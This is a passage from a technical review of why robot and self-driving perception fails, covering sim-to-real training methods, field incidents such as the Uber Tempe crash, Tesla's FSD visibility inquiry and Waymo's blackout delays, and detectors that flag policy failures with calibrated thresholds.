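and made the actions in attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If six of ten attempts succeed and there are no penalties, each success gets a value of 0.82 and each failure −1.22. The student's success rates rose to between 81% and 86%, close to the teachers'. It also learned behaviour that the teacher had never shown, such as moving so that the handle stayed in view.

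In this case the robot had too little information, so reducing its input would not have helped. The extra training can teach a robot where to look, but it can't supply information that is missing from every available view. It also works only if the student already succeeds sometimes, because when every attempt in a group fails, there is no successful attempt to reinforce.

### Choosing simpler inputs

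A policy can also use depth in place of colour. Miki and colleagues simplified the input further on their ANYmal C robot, using a separate program to combine distance measurements from depth cameras or lidar into a map of the ground's height. The policy received only the heights of 52 points around each foot, 208 numbers in all, or about a hundredth as many as in a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels.

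A policy that takes a height map as input doesn't receive details such as the wallpaper or the colour of the floor. Engineers could also switch between lidar and cameras without retraining it, since both produce the same kind of map. But a height map can't show whether the ground is firm. Tall grass and deep snow look like solid ground on it, and a low branch looks like a tall obstacle. For an arm, keypoints such as the coordinates of a cup's rim and handle would be an even smaller input, but the program that finds them can make mistakes too, and the policy would have no image to check them against.

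Building the map takes a lot of computation, so Miki and colleagues wrote a program that does it on a graphics processor. The program updates the map 20 times per second, but the policy runs 50 times per second, so some actions use a slightly outdated map. This matters less for a stationary object, such as a rock, than for a moving one, such as a sliding plate.

### A gate between vision and body sensing

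A walking robot can do without vision if it has to. It can feel the ground through its joints, but only once a foot has touched something, so it has to walk slowly. The policy of Miki and colleagues learns when to use the map and when to rely on proprioception. At each step it computes

$$b'_t,\; h_{t+1} = \text{RNN}(o^p_t,\, l^e_t,\, h_t),$$
$$g_t = \sigma\big(f_a(b'_t)\big),$$
$$b_t = f_b(b'_t) + g_t \odot l^e_t.$$

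Here $o^p_t$ is the proprioception and $l^e_t$ is a list of features extracted from the height map. The RNN is a recurrent network, which carries a memory $h_t$ from one step to the next. It combines $o^p_t$, $l^e_t$ and $h_t$ into a provisional estimate $b'_t$ of the terrain and the robot's situation. A small network $f_a$ then turns this estimate into the gate $g_t$, a list of numbers that the function $\sigma$ keeps between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in the gate multiplies the matching feature of the map. The final estimate $b_t$ combines these gated features with the output of another network, $f_b$. The policy chooses its action from $b_t$ and the proprioception.

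If $f_a$ outputs 4 for some feature, the gate is 0.98 and the feature passes almost unchanged. If it outputs −4, the gate is 0.02 and almost nothing passes. A robot whose foot has just sunk through what looked like ground can therefore reduce the map's influence while keeping any features that are still useful. The map's features also enter the recurrent network without passing through the gate, so the network has to learn separately how much to use them.

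The gate learned from deliberately corrupted maps. In 60% of training attempts, the simulated map had ordinary errors. In 30%, it had large offsets at each foot, as when the robot misjudges its position or steps into something soft. In the remaining 10%, the errors were so large that the map was useless. Some errors changed at every step, while others stayed fixed for the whole attempt, so the policy couldn't remove them by averaging. The student learned to copy its teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true heights from the corrupted map and the feel of the ground.

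The researchers compared this robot's controller with an earlier one that used no vision. Each had ten attempts at climbing a wooden step at each of several heights. With the earlier controller, the robot began to fail often at 20 centimetres, where its front legs caught on the step. With the new one, it reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres and walked on flat ground at 1.2 metres per second, twice as fast as with the earlier controller. These results show how much the robot gains from seeing the ground, whether or not a gate controls that information.

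Other tests show what happens when the map is wrong. The robot prepared to step onto a foam block as if it were solid, sank in and corrected its estimate of the height. With a transparent block in its path, it walked as if the floor were flat until its foot hit the block. The researchers then covered the sensors completely and sent the robot up and down two stairs. It bumped into the first stair, adjusted its steps and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance.

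The robot also completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in Switzerland in 78 minutes, about the time a hiking guide suggests for people. It didn't fall, and stopped only for new batteries and to have a detached shoe reattached. The trial covered one long route, where branches and undergrowth sometimes caused severe errors in the map. In *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain*, van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei (2023) later used the same kind of encoder in a controller for two-legged walking.

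Falling back on touch is dangerous at a cliff edge. The robot's sensors can't see the ground hidden below the edge, so the map has a gap there. According to Miki and colleagues, the policy then acts as if the surface continues, and the robot may step off and fall. Touch can't correct the mistake because there is no ground under the foot. They suggest making the policy's uncertainty explicit, so that the robot could probe doubtful ground with a foot first. The gate helps with unfamiliar and faulty input only when a second sense can provide the missing information in time, and an arm reaching for a cup behind a kettle may have no such sense.

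The controller also learned to hesitate before steps higher than 32 centimetres, because in training such steps had been at or beyond the robot's limits and had usually reduced its reward. This is sensible at a real step of that height, but in front of a clump of grass it would be the excessive caution that overly wide ranges can cause.

### Mixing simulated and real recordings

Despite VIRAL's success, Xue and colleagues doubt that simulation alone will soon produce a general-purpose humanoid. Someone has to build each task in the simulator, tune its physics and design its rewards. They write that for a specific task, a few days of good recordings from a human operator can often outperform months of such work. Real recordings also contain real glare, blur and camera noise. But they are expensive, so many researchers train on a few real recordings and many simulated ones.

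The usual method minimizes a weighted sum of two errors in copying the demonstrations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the probability that the next training example comes from the simulator. With $\alpha = 1$, all training data is simulated, and a value just below 1 adds a little real data (*HyperSim*, 2026).

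Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested this on a Franka Panda arm in a kitchen and a GR-1 humanoid at a table. They recorded 50 real demonstrations for each of the arm's three tasks and 20 for each of the humanoid's. They had two kinds of simulated data. One came from scenes built to resemble the real tasks, and the other from existing collections of other scenes and mostly different tasks. The table gives success rates on the real robots:

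| Training data | Object to sink (arm) | Object to cabinet (arm) | Close door (arm) | Move cup (humanoid) | Shelve milk (humanoid) | Pour ball (humanoid) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 44% | 38% | 10% | 65% | 50% | 65% | 45.3% |
| Real and similar scenes | 67% | 72% | 100% | 95% | 70% | 85% | 81.1% |
| Real and existing collections | 58% | 53% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 76.8% |
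| All three | 72% | 72% | 100% | 85% | 80% | 90% | 83.2% |

Every task improved, but closing the cabinet door accounts for a large part of the gain. Without that task, the average rises by 27 points, from 52.4% to 79.8%, instead of by 38. The humanoid's rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 attempts each. Its drop from 95% to 85% in the cup task when the existing collections were added could therefore well be chance.

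The ratio of simulated to real training examples matters a great deal. For the cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the humanoid did best when 99% of the examples came from the simulator, and it succeeded in 95% of attempts. At 99.9% it succeeded in 60%, and an even split was also worse than 99%. How often training uses each demonstration may explain these results. If all demonstrations are equally long, an even split uses each real one 50 times as often as each simulated one, so the network may memorize the 20 real recordings. At 99%, training uses each real demonstration about half as often as each simulated one. At 99.9%, it uses each real one only a twentieth as often, and a batch of 100 examples usually contains no real images.

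Simulated data helped most with situations missing from the real recordings. Adding simulated data from similar scenes raised the humanoid's success from 10% to 80% when it had to move unfamiliar objects, and from 43% to 100% when the cup was in unfamiliar positions. The arm improved less, from 33% to 50% in one test and from 11% to 28% in another. The simulated camera had to be in roughly the right place, and leaving it in its default position lowered success in the cup task from 95% to 70%. But the cameras didn't have to match exactly, since the simulated data helped even though the humanoid's real camera had a fisheye lens and the simulated one didn't.

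*Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) compares training on simulated demonstrations, real demonstrations and both for a robot hand that moves objects within its grip. Averaged over five objects, the success rate on the real hand was 32.0% after training on simulated demonstrations, 54.0% after training on real ones and 71.3% after training on both. For one of the objects, the researchers kept the number of simulated demonstrations at 10,000 and varied the number of real ones. The benefit of more real demonstrations levelled off at about 200, where the success rate was 93.3% with the mixture and 73.3% with real data alone.

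Adding real data doesn't always help. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid on 100 real demonstrations per task plus either 400 or 800 simulated ones, then tested each mixture in 20 real attempts at each of three tasks. The robot completed the whole task in 28 of 60 attempts with the smaller simulated set and 32 of 60 with the larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the first task, the mixtures succeeded in 9 and 11 of 20 attempts, both worse than training on 800 simulated demonstrations alone. The researchers suspect that the remaining visual differences between real and simulated images limited the benefit. A network that can tell the two kinds of image apart can in principle learn a separate behaviour for each, in which case simulated practice does little to improve its behaviour on real images.

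Mixing real data into the simulated training data makes real sensor input more familiar to the policy, and varied simulated scenes can teach it to ignore irrelevant objects. Mixing doesn't fix the delay caused by a slow computer, and recordings of a human operator don't show how to recover when the policy acts on an old image. There is also no general rule for setting the ratio of real to simulated data. Ye and colleagues list the choice of data mixture among the field's open problems, and finding the best ratio for the cup task required testing each candidate on a robot.

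## Field records and accident investigations

VIRAL's humanoid failed in 5 of its 59 attempts, in a setting its developers had arranged. Robots on farms, in warehouses and on roads work in uncontrolled conditions, and for long enough that rare events happen. But records of this work have no control group, so if a delivery robot stops at a corner in the rain, nobody can tell whether it would have stopped there on a dry day. The companies that run the robots also choose which facts to publish.

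A severe crash can destroy the equipment a Tesla uses to report it, as Senator Markey's office points out in a 2026 letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Tesla then receives no data, so its figures may leave out some of the worst crashes.

### What 99% success means in daily use

Suppose a warehouse robot attempts 500 picks a day and succeeds at 99% of them. It then fails five times a day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of a day without a failure is $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, which is two or three days a year. A robot with VIRAL's success rate would fail about 42 times a day. A robot needs a success rate of 99.993% to fail only once in 30 days, or 15,000 picks.

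Proving such a rate takes a long time. If a robot completes $n$ independent tasks without a failure, the 95% upper limit $p$ on its failure rate satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The owner therefore needs about 45,000 tasks in a row without a failure, or 90 days of work, to show that the robot fails less than once in 15,000 tasks.

The calculation does not account for how serious each failure is. A worker may need a few seconds to pick up a dropped box, while a mistake by a car can kill someone. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, although a change in the weather can affect every robot on a farm at once.

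### Outdoor robots on farms

Burro, an American company, makes wheeled robots that carry and tow loads, mostly outdoors. Burro's *Built for the Jobs Your Current Automation Can't Touch* gives the company's own figures for its fleet: more than 750 robots, over a million hours of data and more than 200,000 miles of autonomous driving. These figures imply an average speed of about 0.2 miles per hour. At 2 miles per hour, a slow walk, the robots would have covered the distance in 100,000 hours, so they probably stood still for most of the recorded time. Their reliability would therefore look much better measured by the hour than by the mile. For example, a thousand stoppages would amount to one per 1,000 hours, or one per 200 miles.

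Vibhor Sood, a co-founder of Burro, describes the conditions behind these figures in The Robot Report's *Building robots for unpredictable, infrastructure-free environments* (2026). The company's robot worked in a 2018 demonstration under controlled conditions. On farms, the same row of plants looked different at dawn, midday and dusk, and changed again with the season, rain, dust and mud. Temperatures ranged from below freezing to 120 degrees Fahrenheit (49 degrees Celsius), and GPS was unreliable under the leaves. Sood's later article, *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (2026), also lists sensor interference and changing greenhouses among the conditions that no simulation predicted.

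Changes in light and season make a robot's input unfamiliar, and leaves that block a GPS signal remove information. Sood's article in *The Robot Report* doesn't describe a robot that received more data than it could process. It also gives no count of stoppages, so readers can't tell from it whether low sun stops more robots than mud.

Sood argues there that simulation alone can't prepare a robot for such places, but Burro still uses it. In a press release for its newest robot, the Grande 44, Burro (2026) states that engineers developed and validated the robot's software in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and also used field data. Sood adds in the release that simulation exposes the robot to conditions that would take years to encounter on site. The two statements are compatible, but both also promote the company, and neither compares robots trained with and without simulation.

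Unfamiliar images don't always cause trouble. *From Argo AI to Bucket Robotics*, a first-hand account on a software vendor's blog, describes a day when every camera image from Argo AI's self-driving cars in Munich had an orange tint. The team suspected a software bug or a hardware fault before it found that dust from the Sahara had coloured the sky. The cars had driven all day without anyone noticing an effect. Nobody ran the same routes under a blue sky for comparison, so the team could have missed a small effect.

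### Robots in warehouses and factories

In a 2026 review of robot capabilities, the research organisation Epoch AI finds that robots already deliver food in several cities, move goods through warehouses and inspect remote sites with high reliability. Robots are not yet used commercially for most industrial and household tasks. The precision these tasks require is a likelier reason for the difference than irrelevant sensory detail, since a city pavement usually contains more such detail than a shelf of boxes. A delivery robot can pass a pedestrian with half a metre to spare, but a gripper has to meet the edge of a box within a centimetre or so, and the box may then slip or bend.

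A reporter for Understanding AI (2026) watched a robot made by the Chinese company Galbot take boxes from the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute. Each item took about 40 seconds, though Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. Whenever the warehouse added a product, Galbot had to train the robot to pick up that item. This limitation concerns unfamiliar objects rather than too much input, because a new box adds almost no data to the image.

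Understanding AI also describes tests by Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0 and π0.5. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 everyday tasks that he expected to be hard for robots, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Three and a half months later, the company demonstrated ten of them. Its robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. To teach it to turn a sock inside out, people guided a robot through 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. This training used real cameras and socks, so a move from simulated to real sensors doesn't explain the failures.

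Small failure rates compound over longer jobs. If a robot completes each step with 99% reliability and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes 82% of 20-step jobs and 37% of 100-step jobs. According to Understanding AI, current robot models aren't reliable enough to link tens or hundreds of varied subtasks.

Humanoid robots work in a few factories and warehouses. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* lists Agility Robotics' Digit, Figure AI's robots at a BMW plant and UBTech's Walker S2, and compares these deployments to narrow, targeted pilots. It reports no task counts, interventions or causes of failure. Lian Jye Su, an analyst it quotes, says the robots quickly fail at tasks they have had too little training for, which is consistent with unfamiliar input causing the failures. Samuel Pasquier of Cisco warns that even short network interruptions can delay a robot's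 decisions, which would leave it acting on old data. Cisco sells industrial networks, and he gives no figures for how often this happens.

A record of a robot's working hours would be of little use without the number of times people intervened. If a robot handles 500 items a day and a worker has to free its gripper five times, the company can report either that the robot handled all 500 items or that it failed at 1% of them. Remote control makes the record harder to interpret because a person who takes over from another room may not appear in a video or be counted in a total. An outsider needs the number of tasks attempted, the number of interventions and the cause of each intervention, such as a bad camera image or a slipping box.

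### The Uber crash in Tempe

Official crash investigations provide much more detail, though only about individual failures. On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras for driving, and it reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct how its software had interpreted the sensor data.

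The software first classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class and the object's earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions and started a new history.

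The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected the woman. The log then shows these changes:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
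| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of these predictions put the woman in the car's path, although she was walking towards it. It takes at least two positions to tell which way someone is moving. If they are only a tenth of a second apart, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second has moved just 14 centimetres between them, which is weak evidence against an assumption that bicycles follow their lane. A history of several seconds would have shown her crossing the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

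At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her to the right. Three tenths of a second later, it predicted that she would be fully in the car's lane, so the plan no longer worked. Avoiding her now required braking harder than Uber's limits allowed. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or required deceleration to change by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

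After the pause, the software would brake hard only if braking within the limits could still prevent a collision. It had no instruction to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. Braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Uber's limits make it possible to estimate when the car could still have stopped. From 44.6 miles per hour, or 19.9 metres per second, it needs 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to build up full deceleration. It covers about 26 metres in that time and slows to 15 metres per second. The remaining distance is

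$$\frac{15^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 16 \text{ metres},$$

for a total of about 42 metres. The logged speeds place the car about 48 metres from the point of impact when the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the left lane, and about 22 metres away when it recognised the emergency. With a correct prediction at the earlier moment, the car could have stopped without exceeding its limits. At 22 metres, braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the speed of the impact only to somewhere between 30 and 35 miles per hour. The lost history therefore mattered more than the one-second pause.

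None of the four meanings of overload fits this crash well. The sensors detected the woman in time, and there is no sign in the log that the computer had fallen behind. The situation could be called unfamiliar, because the designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, but the software also failed because it discarded old data that it needed. The NTSB did not cite simulator training as a cause in any of its findings, and Uber's test fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

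The perception software was only one of several causes. The car's single operator was watching a television programme on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off during autonomous driving, partly because the brake unit couldn't prioritise commands from two systems.

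Volvo later simulated how its built-in system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before hitting her in the other three. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the result is better evidence about the braking rules than about how well the sensors would have detected her on a dark road. Uber revised its software to keep an object's history when the object's class changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber had already studied this crash when it wrote the revision, so the claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unexpected situation.

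### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) handles poor visibility. Unlike the Uber case, this one concerns what the sensors could detect. FSD is a driver assistance system that a person has to supervise. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view deteriorates and warn the driver.

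NHTSA published its first results in March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed other crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

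Glare comes closest to the everyday meaning of sensory overload because too much light reaches the camera. It removes contrast without giving the network more pixels to process. If a pixel can record brightness from 0 to 255, and sunlight makes both a white lorry and the sky behind it brighter than the maximum, the camera records both as 255. No later processing of that image can find the edge between them. Dust also hides objects, by blocking or scattering their light. The images may also differ from those in training, but NHTSA's findings don't show how often Tesla's training data included such conditions.

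When a camera image lacks contrast, the software has too little information, and a second kind of sensor could supply some of what is missing. Radar doesn't depend on sunlight, so Tesla's decision to remove it is important, but the nine crashes don't show how many radar would have prevented. To find out, researchers would need crash rates for similar cars with and without radar, over similar distances in similar weather. Nine may also be too low a count, since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have hidden some crashes.

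Tesla began work on an update to its warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. The company concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. When the regulator published its results, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The regulator doesn't mention simulator training in its summary, so these crashes are not evidence of a failed transfer from simulation.

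On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which it estimates covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more evidence about whether drivers receive warnings early enough to react. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that the request has 24 parts and includes an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The original deadline was 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla longer for some answers. The inquiry has established reasons for concern, but an engineering analysis is not a finding that the cars have a defect.

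In a more recent crash, in October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. They had not confirmed that FSD was active, or that glare from emergency lights or any other visual problem contributed. Until investigators can establish these facts from the car's data, the crash isn't evidence for or against any explanation of perception failure.

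### Waymo's cars in a power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis had difficulties in San Francisco because remote staff could not keep up with their requests for confirmation. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and switched off many traffic lights. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some added to the traffic jams while they waited for an answer.

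Such a backlog grows like a queue of camera images that arrive faster than a computer can process them. In a made-up example, if 20 people each need 30 seconds per request and 60 requests arrive every minute, 600 cars are waiting after half an hour, and a car that sends a request then will wait 15 minutes. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car.

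The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a much less favourable account in its summary of that hearing. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, including an ambulance that was delayed by 40 minutes and firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. The summary also puts the number of stalled taxis at more than 1,500. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025), a local news report from the same week, describes a fleet of hundreds, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The larger number might include some cars more than once.

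There were 63 retrievals and about 7,000 crossings of dark signals, or roughly one retrieval for every 110 crossings. The two counts come from different organisations, and some cars may have stalled away from a signal. Still, the comparison shows how a success rate near 99% can coexist with citywide disruption. The failures were also correlated, because one fire affected cars across the city. A remote centre may easily handle 500 requests over a day but not in ten minutes.

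Waymo's delays during a power cut are the clearest field example of input arriving faster than a system can process it. The delays arose from the limited capacity of the people who answered the cars' confirmation requests and from the rule that generated those requests. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. The available accounts don't show that any car's own computer fell behind or that the cameras failed to recognise unlit traffic signals. Waymo doesn't attribute the delays to simulator training.

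Waymo responded by sending its cars details of regional power cuts, so that a car approaching a dark signal can take the wider outage into account and proceed more decisively. If this works, a slight increase in each car's input will reduce the number of requests to staff in the remote centre.

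## Tests of systems that detect perception failure and make the robot safe

Waymo's cars requested help at dark traffic signals because engineers had written a rule for this. A learned policy has no such rule for images unlike its training images, and it still outputs a movement. If glare hides a hand beside a cup that a robot arm is reaching for, stopping the arm would only leave the task unfinished, but the policy may well send the gripper towards the cup at full speed, through the place where the hand is.

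A separate safety check may not help if it relies on the same image as the policy. Suppose the policy misses a hand once in 1,000 times, and a laser scanner at the edge of the table misses it once in 100. If these misses are independent, both miss the hand once in 100,000 times. But if the safety check gets the hand's position from the policy's own vision network, it fails whenever the policy does, and the rate stays at one in 1,000. Two different sensors can also fail together, for instance when dust covers both.

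Researchers have built detectors that run alongside a robot's policy. At each step, the detector computes a score for how likely the robot is to fail and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### Distance from the training data

One kind of detector measures how unusual the robot's current situation is. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, do this with a VLA's features, the numbers it computes just before its last layer:

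1. After training, they run the training demonstrations through the VLA once and record the features.
2. They calculate the average $\mu$ of these features and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together.
3. While the robot works, they calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance of the current features $f$ from the average:

$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu).$$

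The formula gives more weight to features that vary less. Suppose two unrelated features both average 10, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A value of 12 adds $(2/2)^2 = 1$ to the squared distance in the first feature and $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$ in the second. The full method calculates a distance for each action in the chunk and uses the largest.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train a separate network on successful demonstrations. It learns to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise. It tends to turn an unfamiliar observation into numbers too large for such noise, and their size measures how unfamiliar the observation is.

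Neither method needs examples of failure, but unfamiliar input doesn't always cause failure. A new tablecloth can raise the score even if the arm still lifts the cup. Xu and colleagues also found that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was closed, than on the images, so a detector like that could miss a fogged lens.

### Disagreement

Another approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to be similar for familiar images and to differ for unfamiliar ones. Running several large models takes a lot of computation, however, so researchers usually compare several outputs of one model. A method called STAC draws up to 256 possible action chunks at every step and checks whether they fit the previous step's chunks. Xu and colleagues found that each check took 1.45 seconds, while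 computing their own score took 0.04 seconds or less.

Seligmann and colleagues avoid the extra samples by comparing each new chunk with the unused end of the previous one. Suppose the old chunk would put the hand 40 centimetres along the table at a given moment, and the new one would put it at 25. The detector divides this 15-centimetre disagreement by a measure of the hand's speed, because a change of plan matters more during slow, precise work. It then smooths the result by giving each new value a weight of 10%, since a policy may have a good reason to change its plan once. A constant disagreement therefore takes seven updates to raise the score halfway to its final level.

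Because a policy that is consistently wrong produces no disagreement, Seligmann and colleagues raise an alarm if either the disagreement or the feature distance is too high. The combined check adds only 1% to 2% to the VLA's computing time, but it can still miss a robot that confidently stops too early or ignores its instruction.

### Predictors trained on failures

A third kind of detector learns from past failures. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that computes a failure score from a VLA's internal activations. To train it, the researchers ran VLAs on many tasks and labelled each run a success or failure. In one set of simulated tests, activations from failing runs of different tasks fell in the same region, so a detector might detect failure in tasks it was not trained on.

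These labels apply to whole runs. If the arm drops the cup halfway through, every step counts as failing, including those after the drop, and the detector may learn to recognise a dropped cup instead of a loosening grip. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore train their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the failure (*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*).

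Run length can also reveal whether a run failed. In LIBERO, a run ends early if it succeeds and otherwise continues until the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would appear perfect. SAFE avoids this by comparing all runs of a task at the same length.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration chooses the alarm threshold from successful runs that the detector has not trained on. In its simplest form, engineers record the highest score in each of $n$ such runs and sort these values from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to a fraction $\alpha$ of successful runs, they use the value at position

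$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 18. If the four highest values are 0.55, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.70, the threshold is 0.62.

A new successful run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, which has a 2/20, or 10%, chance. The 10% is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set of 19 runs can give a worse threshold. Stricter limits need more data, with at least 999 successful runs needed for a limit of 0.1%.

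Many detectors use a threshold that changes during the run, because the score may rise even in a normal run when the gripper touches something. *FailureSpot* (2026), SAFE, and Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect all do this. Seligmann and colleagues keep their threshold constant because some of their tasks vary too much in length.

The basic guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Podolinsky and colleagues add a second target, the share of failures that the detector must catch before they happen. Their method sets no threshold if the calibration data can't support both targets.

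### When conditions change

The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, so it is weakest in the unfamiliar conditions that the detector is meant to catch. Suppose afternoon sun adds 0.1 to every score without affecting the arm's success. Any run that would have peaked above 0.52 now crosses the threshold of 0.62. If eight of the 19 calibration runs peaked above 0.52, roughly 40% of successful runs will cause false alarms, up from 10%. A change that lowered the scores would hide failures.

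Xu and colleagues observed this on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. They calibrated their detectors in familiar conditions, then crumpled the towel and added a spatula, or used a towel of a new colour. With the old thresholds, most detectors performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms reflected a real decline, but the false-alarm limit no longer held. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions can correct this, if the robot succeeds often enough to supply them.

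New tasks cause similar problems. On three of the five benchmarks in *SAFE*, false alarms on unseen tasks exceeded the chosen limit. In simulation, a method by Podolinsky and colleagues met its false-alarm target on unseen tasks in 40% to 86% of the experiments in which it set a threshold, compared with at most 21% for older calibration methods. But the new method set no threshold in four to seven of 14 experiments, depending on the target. The older methods always set a threshold, so their figure includes experiments that the new method's figure leaves out.

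Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, instead vary the conditions deliberately, adding distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration runs, much as domain randomization does for a policy. This variation prepares the detector for changes its builders anticipated, but not necessarily for others. They report that a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs outperformed one trained only on real runs.

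### Results on real robots

For the SAFE tests, a Franka arm made 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each of 13 tasks. The researchers measured the chance that a detector gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one, where guessing gives 50%. On tasks the detectors had not seen, no method exceeded 64%. In simulation, the best version of SAFE averaged 78%.

Xu and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of about 74% on their two-armed robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left uninterrupted, so a detector that caught 74% of failures and interrupted 26% of successful runs would get this result. The figure uses whichever of their scores did best in each setting, which an engineer wouldn't know in advance.

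Rajaprakash and colleagues tested their detectors with clutter, changed lighting and new objects. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision):

| Method | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

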